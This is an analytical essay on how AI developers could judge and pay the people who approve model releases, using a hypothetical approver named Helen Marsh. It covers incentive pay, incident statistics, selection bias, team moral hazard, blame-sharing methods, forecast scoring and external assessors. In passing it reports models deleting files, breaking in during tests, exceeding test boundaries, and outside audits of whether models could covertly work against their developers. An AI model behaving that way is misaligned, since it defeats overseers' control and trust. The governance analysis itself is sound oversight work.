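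If the approver gains *R* from a safe release and loses *L* after a harmful one, she breaks even when the chance of harm is *R*/(*R* + *L*). For her to refuse whenever that chance exceeds 1%, *L* must be 99 times *R*, so a bonus of $100,000 for each safe release would need a penalty of $9.9 million. If the company can't collect that much, it has to shrink the bonus, and a very small bonus gives her little reason to risk the penalty.

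A flat salary avoids the calculation, but adding malus for harmful releases again gives the approver a financial reason to refuse, since nobody can prove that a refused model would have been safe. An approver who refused every model would soon lose her job, because the company needs models to sell. She is more likely to delay borderline models or release them to fewer customers, and for the most dangerous models this may be what society wants. The loan officers also had motives besides money, since they turned down about a fifth of applications even when they earned a bonus for every approval and nothing for a refusal.

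Taking back pay after a catastrophe would do almost nothing for the victims. Stumpf and Tolstedt lost about $135 million, less than 5% of the $3 billion that Wells Fargo later paid to settle federal investigations. The threat of losing pay can help only by deterring a bad decision, and only if the approver expects the company to survive and its directors to act. If the company went bankrupt, she would probably lose her unpaid awards whether or not anyone found her at fault.

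Malus makes more sense for earlier and smaller failures, which a company can prove before a disaster happens. The company could cut an approver's award if she concealed a test result, ignored a written objection or restarted a test without finding out why an alarm had gone off. A 10% loss she thinks is almost certain may influence her more than a total loss she can barely imagine. OpenAI's plan to consider safety cases and incident response in leaders' performance reviews could lead to such cuts, if the reviews affect pay.

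Someone would still have to impose the cut on a powerful colleague. A committee of outside directors, preferably without large shareholdings, could do it, and the company could freeze unpaid awards while the committee investigates. The committee would find it harder to cut the pay of a chief executive who controls much of the shareholder vote, but it could at least publish and explain its decision, including a decision not to cut.

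## Why incident counts say little about one approver

A committee deciding whether to cut Helen Marsh's award would probably start by asking how many of her approvals had ended badly. To answer fairly, it would need decision-level data, with one row per approval giving the approver, the evidence, the risk estimate and the outcome. It should also include the requests she refused. Part of the imaginary company's dataset might look like this, with the evidence left out to save space.

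| Request | Approver | Estimated chance of a serious incident | Decision | What the company knows by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: release a model through the API | Marsh | 2% | Approved | The model sometimes deleted files; no serious incident |
| May: resume a paused training run | Marsh | 8% | Refused | Nothing, because the run never resumed |
| June: use a model inside the company | Research director | 1% | Approved | No incident found |
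| November: give more customers access | Marsh | 1% | Approved | No incident found in five weeks |

No AI developer appears to publish anything like this. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident comes closest, but it covers only the decisions around one serious failure. Working out how often approvals go wrong also requires records of the approvals that went well.

### Too few approvals and too few incidents

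Suppose a careful approver's decisions lead to a serious incident 1% of the time, and a careless approver's 2% of the time. Twice as many serious incidents would matter a great deal to the public, but the difference is hard to detect. A standard formula gives the number of approvals a researcher needs from each person:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the researcher an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first bracket squared is 7.84. The second is 0.0099 + 0.0196, or 0.0295, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0001. The result is about 2,300 approvals for each approver, which would take 44 years at one a week.

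| Careful approver's incident rate | Careless approver's incident rate | Approvals needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 10% | About 100 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |

A tenfold difference would show up much sooner, though colleagues would probably notice someone that reckless from how she worked. The last row gives the statistical reason for also counting near misses, which are more common than disasters.

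A clean record is also weak evidence. Suppose Marsh has made 30 approvals without a serious incident. If her true rate of serious incidents per approval is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 9.5%, more than nine times the careful approver's rate.

The committee might instead ask how likely Marsh is to be careless. Suppose it has no idea at first and puts the chance at 50%. The probability of 30 approvals without an incident is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.740, for a careful approver and 0.98³⁰, or about 0.545, for a careless one. After seeing her clean record, the committee should lower its estimate to 0.545 ÷ (0.545 + 0.740), or about 42%.

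One incident in the 30 would raise that figure to only about 60%. Marsh would need about 290 clean approvals in a row to bring it down to 5%, and even a careful approver has only about a 5% chance of that.

Comparing many approvers at once makes it easier to mistake bad luck for carelessness. If ten equally careful people each make 30 approvals, and each approval has a 1% chance of leading to an incident, there is about a 31% chance that at least one person will have two or more incidents and rank last.

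### Who gets the difficult cases

These calculations treat every request as equally risky, but a sensible company gives its hardest requests to its most experienced people. Suppose a hard request has a 3% risk of an incident with a careful approver and 6% with a careless one, while an easy request has a 0.5% risk with a careful approver and 1% with a careless one. A careful senior approver whose requests are 80% hard would have an incident rate of 2.5%. A careless junior approver whose requests are only 10% hard would look safer, with a rate of 1.5%.

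Researchers can adjust incident counts for a case's difficulty only if somebody recorded it. An approver who expects to be ranked has a reason to avoid cases that she alone knows are difficult.

American heart surgeons seem to have done something similar. New York began publishing death rates after bypass surgery for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted these "report cards" for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare what happened next in the two states with trends in the rest of the country.

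The study covered about 1.8 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, as well as everyone who had a bypass. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but they have little influence over who has a heart attack. In the two states with report cards, the group of patients receiving bypasses became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to bypass patients elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier.

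More heart attack patients had bypass surgery after the report cards, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%. Their death rate also rose in one version of the analysis, though not clearly in another.

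Dranove and colleagues attribute the report cards' apparent success among people who had the operation to surgeons operating on healthier people. In their data, these patients' death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had also found an improvement but credited better care. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

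The report cards did some good. Teaching hospitals, which may be better at difficult cases, took on more of the very ill. The data cover at most four years after publication began, and Dranove and colleagues warn that the long-run effects could be better. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania to affect heart patients, although the harm to sicker patients also appeared when the researchers compared the two states only with three of their neighbours.

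Marsh would have more ways than a surgeon to improve her figures. She could leave the decision on a worrying model to the research director, or decide that a small change doesn't need approval. She could also lower her incident rate without making anyone safer by splitting one risky release into a dozen steps, eleven of them almost harmless.

Avoiding hard cases does less damage in AI than in surgery if it means that nobody releases a dangerous model, because a patient whom every surgeon turns away is still ill. It does more damage if the model goes to a less careful approver. The company could keep the figures private to reduce the temptation to avoid hard cases. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from two studies that report cards change the choice of patients only when they are public, but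 that unpublished report cards don't improve quality. An approver may also care more about what her chief executive thinks of her figures than about what the public thinks.

### The models that nobody released

Nobody will ever observe what the training run Marsh refused in May would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if the judge releases him, so the defendants whose behaviour researchers can observe are not a random sample.

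Suppose an approver receives 100 requests. Ten carry a 20% risk of a serious incident and the other 90 carry a 0.5% risk. If she refuses only the ten dangerous ones, the expected incident rate among her approvals is 0.5%. A colleague who refuses the same ten and 50 of the low-risk ones has the same expected rate. Incident rates would make them look equally good, even though the colleague held up 50 more models for little benefit.

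Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to underrepresented cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that such corrections often fail when the decision determines whether an outcome is observed, even if researchers can see everything the decision-maker saw. For example, if every approver at an AI developer refuses models that can break into well-defended servers without human help, there are no outcomes from such models, so researchers have nothing to weight.

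Researchers can partly solve this problem in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, because the people a lenient judge releases give some idea of how those held by a strict judge would have behaved. An AI developer may have no one to compare, since it may have only one approver for each kind of decision, and releasing a dangerous model to collect the missing data would be indefensible. The Indian loan-officer experiment mostly avoided the problem by using old loans with known results.

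OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra would add nothing to anyone's incident count, whether it was one of the best approval decisions of 2026 or kept a useful model from customers for little reason.

### Late, hidden and shared harm

The November row in the dataset records no incident, but only five weeks have passed. As in banking, bad decisions may not be discovered for years. If half of an AI developer's harmful approvals were still undiscovered when the committee reviewed Marsh's record, her 30 apparently clean approvals would be compatible with a true incident rate of up to 19%, twice the earlier limit. The chance that she is careless would fall only from 50% to 46%.

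Some harm comes to light only if someone looks for it. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts, and a company that hadn't searched would have recorded fewer incidents. An approver who insists on thorough monitoring can therefore have more recorded incidents than a less careful one who doesn't.

A single flaw can affect many releases. If five models use the same safeguard and attackers learn to disable it, all five approvals may lead to incidents on the same day. A review committee would be wrong to count these as five separate signs that the approver is careless, and five releases without incidents would be equally weak evidence that the approver is careful.

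Statisticians allow for such links by multiplying the number of cases they need by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of approvals that share a possible weakness. The value of *ρ* runs from 0, if their outcomes are unrelated, to 1, if they always succeed or fail together. With groups of five and a *ρ* of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so each approver would need about 6,900 approvals instead of 2,300.

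### When the result depends on a team

Even a reliable difference between two approvers' incident rates might have little to do with either approver. Suppose Marsh approves whatever her evaluation and security leads clear, and each lead makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases. Her incident rate will be about 2%. Another approver works the same way, but her leads make half as many mistakes, so her rate is about 1%. This gap is the same size as the one between the careful and careless approvers, but it comes entirely from the leads. With 2,300 approvals from each approver, an analyst could establish that the gap exists but not what caused it.

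A company that can't tell whose work caused a result might reward or punish the whole team, but this is hard to do well. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) considered teams in which only the members' combined output can be observed. He proved that if the members divide all of that output among themselves, no way of dividing it will lead every member to put in the best amount of effort.

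Suppose Marsh and her two leads share the company's gains and losses equally. An extra week of testing would save the company an expected $90,000, and the evaluation lead would do the work for anything over $50,000. The testing is worth doing, but the lead's share of the saving is only $30,000, so she doesn't do it.

Changing the shares can't fix this for everyone. When effort is at its best level, each person values the last hour she gives up at exactly what her work in that hour adds to the total. She will work that hour only if she receives everything it adds. So all three people would have to receive a full dollar for each extra dollar the team produced, but the team has only that one dollar to hand out.

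A pay rule with sudden jumps doesn't help either, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmström's theorem. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter slacking. These cuts add up to more than the lost output, but a team that pays out exactly what it produces can cut total pay only by the amount lost.

Holmström's solution is to make the team lose more than the value of its shortfall. Each member gets a fixed sum if the team meets its target and nothing if it falls short, and an outsider keeps whatever is not paid out. If one person's slacking makes the team miss its target, she loses her whole payment, and nobody has to find out who was responsible.

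Taking everyone's bonus after a shortfall works in the basic model because output depends only on effort, so a shortfall proves that somebody slacked. A serious incident at an AI developer proves much less, because even careful teams sometimes have one. Careless teams usually don't, so taking all three people's bonuses after every incident would punish some careful teams and leave most careless ones alone.

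Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that an outsider who keeps the forfeited money wants the team to fail. He shows that a team can do without an outsider if its members dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose. A "scapegoat" contract punishes one member chosen at random after a shortfall and shares the proceeds among the others. A "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who receives everything, and it works in a wider range of conditions. Either would be hard to defend at a real company, though choosing a scapegoat at random, by a rule agreed in advance, might be fairer than letting senior managers choose one after an incident.

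A more practical remedy is to measure more than the final result. Battaglini finds in *Joint Production in Teams* that a team can generally solve Holmström's problem if it measures enough separate aspects of its output. The number of measures must exceed the total number of choices the members make divided by one less than the number of members. Three people who make one choice each need more than 3 ÷ 2 measures, so two are enough. If each made ten choices, they would need more than 30 ÷ 2, so at least 16.

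An employer that sees only a team's joint result can write better incentive contracts for small teams than for large ones, according to *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990). A frontier release may depend on hundreds of people, so its success or failure gives the company very little basis for setting any one person's pay.

### Dividing responsibility for one incident

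Investigators could still try to divide responsibility after a particular incident. Suppose attackers use the imaginary company's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The evaluation lead had cleared the model without noticing that it would help with such an attack if someone phrased the request in an unusual way. The security lead had cleared it without noticing a weakness that let attackers turn off the safeguards. The harm required Marsh's approval and a wrong clearance, but either of the two wrong clearances would have been enough.

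The simplest test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened anyway. Marsh could have prevented it by refusing. If the evaluation lead alone had done her job properly, the attackers would still have succeeded through the security weakness. The harm would also have happened if the security lead alone had done the job properly. So by this test neither lead is responsible, although together they could have prevented the harm. This is a small version of the problem of many hands.

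*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a larger version. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he decides that holding back would be pointless and overfishes too. None of them could have saved the fish alone, but the group is plainly to blame if it could easily have agreed on limits.

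Friedenberg and Halpern first work out how much blame the group deserves, then divide it using the Shapley value, which is a person's average contribution over every order in which people could join the group. For the hospital attack, investigators would add the two mistakes and Marsh's approval one at a time, in every possible order, and check whose act completes the conditions for harm.

| Order in which the acts are added | Whose act makes the harm possible |
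|---|---|
| Marsh, evaluation lead, security lead | Evaluation lead |
| Marsh, security lead, evaluation lead | Security lead |
| Evaluation lead, Marsh, security lead | Marsh |
| Security lead, Marsh, evaluation lead | Marsh |
| Evaluation lead, security lead, Marsh | Marsh |
| Security lead, evaluation lead, Marsh | Marsh |

Marsh completes the conditions in four of the six orders, so her share is 2/3. Each lead does so once and gets 1/6.

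The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a group's blame that meets three conditions: it distributes all the blame, it ignores people's names, and it gives a person at least as much blame in one situation as in another if they contribute at least as much to every possible group in the first. The first condition is the most disputed. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so nobody can say how much came from the carrots. If he is right, some of the blame may belong only to the group as a whole.

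*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) offers a method called average participation, which can leave some blame unassigned. In the hospital attack case, the three people can form seven groups, counting each person alone as a group. Five of these groups could have prevented the harm by acting properly: Marsh alone, Marsh with either lead, the two leads together, and all three. Each of the five is assigned one-seventh of the blame, divided equally among its members. Marsh therefore receives 1/7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 1/3, and each lead receives 4/21, or about 19%, which leaves 2/7 unassigned.

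*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. These degrees are not shares of a total. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's voters was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

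The hospital attack already depended on Marsh's approval, so her degree of responsibility is 1. The evaluation lead's mistake would have been decisive only if the security lead had done his job properly. That is one change, so each lead has a degree of 1/2. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

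The results change if the security lead's work was sound and only the evaluation lead made a mistake.

| Method | Marsh, if both leads erred | Each lead, if both erred | Marsh, if only the evaluation lead erred | Evaluation lead, if only she erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the harm depended on this act alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average participation | 1/3 | 4/21 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
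| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Marsh does the same thing in both versions of the story, but when a second colleague also makes a mistake, her Shapley share rises, her share under average participation falls, and her degree of responsibility stays at 1. A company that linked pay to one of these figures would first have to explain why it chose that method.

The figures in the table also don't reflect what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Marsh thought there was a 10% chance that at least one clearance was wrong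 in a way that would lead to this harm, her degree of blame would also be 0.1.

Investigators may want to use the estimate Marsh should have had, as a court might do with a doctor who never read about a drug's side effects. If an evaluator had warned her that the tests were too short, a reasonable estimate might have been 30%, which would triple her degree of blame. Investigators would find the warning in the decision record, but they would still have to choose the number.

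Friedenberg and Halpern also consider how much a person would have lost by acting differently. In their example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill everyone agrees is good. If one member would have lost 2,000 units by changing her vote, her blame is about 0.073. If she would have lost only 500, it rises to about 0.120, even though the committee's total blame is the same. At an AI developer, people could easily disagree about how much Marsh would have lost by refusing. Her colleagues might imagine a few awkward meetings, while she might have expected to lose her job.

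What counts as normal could matter too. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for normality, because people tend to pick out unusual events as causes. If approvers routinely accept clearances from trusted leads, the leads' mistakes may look like the cause. If approvers normally check the evidence themselves, Marsh's failure to do so would stand out more as a cause.

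Courts already have to divide responsibility for joint harm. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez in which the Shapley value matched some past decisions about damages. But a victim can sometimes recover all the damages from any one of the people responsible, who must then try to collect the others' shares. This protects the victim if some of them can't pay, which is a different purpose from measuring blame.

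Investigators must also decide whom to include. Suppose the company's chief executive had insisted on an early launch, and the harm would not have happened otherwise. When investigators add the chief executive to the calculation, Marsh's Shapley share falls from 2/3 to 5/12, the chief executive also gets 5/12, and each lead gets 1/12. Marsh's part in the release hasn't changed, but investigators who left out the chief executive would have assigned her much more of the blame.

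Each added person also doubles the number of combinations of acts to consider. With four people, investigators have to judge what would have happened in 16 combinations, nearly all of which never took place. With 20 people, there are more than a million.

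## Other ways to judge an approver's decisions

Helen Marsh's 30 approvals without a serious incident showed almost nothing about how careful she is. But the records of those approvals may also include several near misses and broken rules, dozens of predictions that proved right or wrong, and 30 sets of reasons that someone else could read.

### Near misses and broken rules

Suppose 20% of one approver's decisions lead to a near miss or a breach of company rules, compared with 40% of another's. Detecting that difference with the same test used for incidents would take about 80 decisions from each approver, or about a year and a half if each makes one decision a week.

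This shortcut works only if near misses predict disasters. If an agent escapes from a badly configured test, other agents may escape too, but the event is little evidence of whether criminals will steal the model's weights. Barnett and Wang (2000) compared American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that the pattern could be chance, or the safer airlines may have reported more of their incidents. Either way, ranking those airlines by their incidents would have been misleading. Similarly, the Deepwater Horizon explosion happened in the year that Transocean, the rig's owner, had its best injury statistics.

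Near-miss counts also depend on people's willingness to report. If two approvers both have near misses on 40% of their decisions, but one approver's team reports only half of its near misses, that team's rate will appear to be 20%. After 80 decisions each, the company would probably conclude that the less honest team was safer.

American pilots and air traffic controllers send reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. If someone breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty. Nobody can use the database to judge or rank pilots, which is a large part of why they contribute to it.

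An AI developer could avoid some of this conflict by counting what automated monitors detect, since that doesn't require anyone to confess, but people still decide where to look. In a 4 August notice on cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. If the company counted these incidents against whoever approved the outside testing, it would discourage the next approver from arranging any.

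Breaches of procedure, such as skipping a required test, are better evidence about an approver because they concern her own conduct. A reviewer can count them even if the model never caused harm. But they are a poor guide to her judgement, since an approver can follow every rule and still approve a model she should have refused.

### Scoring the risk estimates

Marsh put the chance of a serious incident at 2% when she approved the March release. A scoring rule assigns such a forecast a number based on what happened. The rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

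The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (*f* − *o*)². Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln *f* if the event happened and −ln(1 − *f*) if it didn't. Lower is better for both, and both are proper. If the true probability is *p*, the expected Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

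The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is smallest when *f* equals *p*. An approver who says 1% when the true probability is 2% adds only (0.01)², or 0.0001, to the unavoidable 0.0196.

Suppose the company charged the approver $100,000 multiplied by her Brier score. Halving her estimate of the risk would cost her $10 on average. In the earlier pay example, going ahead instead of delaying preserved $200,000 of the approver's wealth, so a proper scoring rule would hardly discourage her from understating the danger. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, with an infinitely bad score for saying 0% if the event happens, but it can't make rare events more informative.

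The table shows what an approver loses by stating half the true probability. The last column gives the number of independent forecasts needed to show from Brier scores, by the same statistical standards as before, that she is doing worse than someone who states the true probability.

| Stated probability | True probability | Extra Brier score | Extra logarithmic score | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
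| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.004 | About 6,100 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | About 500 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.10 | About 190 |

It therefore makes sense to ask approvers to forecast things that happen often. Before the March release, Marsh could have estimated the chance that the longer tests would find the model deleting files, that outside testers would get around the four-hour cap within two weeks, or that the company would have to tighten a safeguard in the first month. At ten forecasts per release, she would reach 190 after 19 releases, although she would need more in practice because forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. Some of these forecasts can be checked even when she refuses a release, since the company can still finish the tests.

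An approver who is judged on her forecasts might try to influence the results. If she predicts that a model will refuse 95% of forbidden requests, she has a reason to prefer an easy set of requests, so someone else should choose the requests and judge the model's responses. Even an honest record of good forecasts about tests would not prove that she can judge the risk of a catastrophe, which no forecaster has had much practice doing.

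No AI developer appears to publish scored risk forecasts by its approvers, or to have said that it keeps them. In a related exercise, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on some coding problems, and registered the prediction before training ended, according to its 2023 technical report. That was a company's forecast of ability, whereas an approver would be forecasting harm. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that developers don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or prove false. An approver's written probability for a well-defined event would be a small claim of this kind.

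### Reviewing decisions without knowing the result

Other people can also judge whether a decision was sensible by reading the approver's reasons, provided they don't know how it turned out. In one case that Baron and Hershey used in 1988 to demonstrate outcome bias, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students judged the decision more favourably if they read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

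Experts also judge decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

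Good luck can mislead reviewers as well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to assess the manager of an imaginary space mission. A manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck got ratings about as good as one whose mission had gone smoothly. Reviewers may likewise give good ratings to an approver who releases a dangerous model that happens to do no damage.

A company could prevent much of this by having outsiders review a random sample of approvals within a few weeks, before anyone knows the results. It could also remove the outcomes from older records and mix harmful approvals with harmless ones. Removing the outcome wouldn't work for the Hugging Face incident, because any qualified reviewer would recognise it.

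Hiding the outcome from reviewers discards some information, since a disaster slightly raises the chance that the approver was careless. Reviewers could rate the decision once before they learn the outcome and again afterwards, and the company could keep both ratings.

Disagreement between reviewers is harder to fix. Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996) found that pairs of anaesthetists agreed on the standard of care in only 62% of 103 malpractice claims. Hayward and Hofer (2001) asked trained doctors to judge whether better care could have prevented deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The average of two doctors' ratings had a reliability of 0.34, on a scale where 0 means ratings are pure noise and 1 means reviewers agree perfectly. Reaching 0.8 would take about 16 doctors per case, according to the standard formula for averaging ratings.

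AI developers are unlikely to find 16 independent experts for each approval. Reviewers would probably agree more often on narrow questions, such as whether the approver answered the tester's objection, than on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Three reviewers who each answer ten narrow questions may be more useful than a larger panel that gives each approval a score out of ten.

Experts have already disagreed about a developer's judgement. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed the danger that AI systems could soon automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both organisations had seen extensive internal data. An approver who treated the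 threshold as uncrossed might have made a reasonable decision or missed a warning, and a reviewer with full access might not have been able to tell which.

### What the embedded assessors can see

In 2026 outsiders gained more access to AI developers, though mostly to study models rather than the people who approve them. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or analyse AI systems.

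Apollo's team of six has four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

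thezvi points out that none of these projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, may come closest, because OpenAI and Transluce intend it to cover how test results inform release decisions. That could reveal whether alarming results usually delay a release. It would not necessarily reveal who overrode them.

The assessors also depend on OpenAI for much of what they learn. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. So the assessors might never meet an evaluator who has a complaint about an approver. In September, Altman promised employee-like access, and the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October regard these terms as a retreat from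 that promise.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule for interviews is stricter, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an evaluator said that her boss had ignored a warning, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as a decision record written at the time, to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could at least disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though some of the most troubling approvals of 2026 were for internal use.

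These terms are still better than earlier ones. When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it had METR review the experiments it used to judge whether criminals could make the model dangerous, but hired no embedded assessors. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which reached the Safety Advisory Group, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this kind of review "confirmatory", because outsiders check how a developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could freely publish findings based on public information, but OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk based on anything else. METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

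Anthropic gives METR more freedom than other evaluators. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, for example, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

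The word "practices" seems broad enough to cover how Anthropic approves training runs and releases. METR has already seen some internal deliberation. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read a draft of the company's internal review of that report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. No published term gives METR the job of judging individuals, and METR couldn't discipline anyone it did judge.

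Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. A bank inspector who finds that a manager ignored warnings can refer her to an authority that can fine her. METR can only publish its findings, and it can't see some material, including legally privileged documents. If Anthropic's lawyers ran the inquiry into an incident, METR probably couldn't see their interviews with the approver.

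Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" but can't publish everything relevant to them, so it relies on evaluators to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. The first large test of this approach, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was only partly reassuring. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

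Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying this assessment was separate from the embedded scheme. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. If a parliamentary committee can't see the evidence about a company's research speed, it is unlikely to get a file on one executive's approvals.

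### Deadlines and dangerous drugs

A dataset that can't rank approvers can still reveal conditions that make everyone's decisions worse. The best example comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. A 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return it accepted deadlines for its reviews, initially six months for priority drugs and twelve for most others.

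*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the last two months before them. Drugs approved in those two months were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The researchers originally estimated that these drugs had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. They were also more likely to get a severe safety warning after approval.

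That interval is so wide that the withdrawals alone could establish little. FDA staff then challenged the data in a letter to the same journal, and Carpenter and colleagues corrected errors in their dataset, so the original figures are no longer a reliable guide to the size of the effect. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found a rush of approvals before deadlines and more safety problems among the drugs approved in the rush.

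The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer to review. This counts against the explanation that difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline. The 2012 study also found signs in the records of the FDA's advisory committees that deadlines cut short the late stages of discussion. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it is strong enough to justify an agency reconsidering its timetable.

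The researchers needed the dates of the applications, deadlines and decisions, and a record of what happened to the drugs, but they didn't need to know which official had signed each approval. AI developers could collect similar data by recording, for each approval, when the approver received the final test results and when the company had planned to launch.

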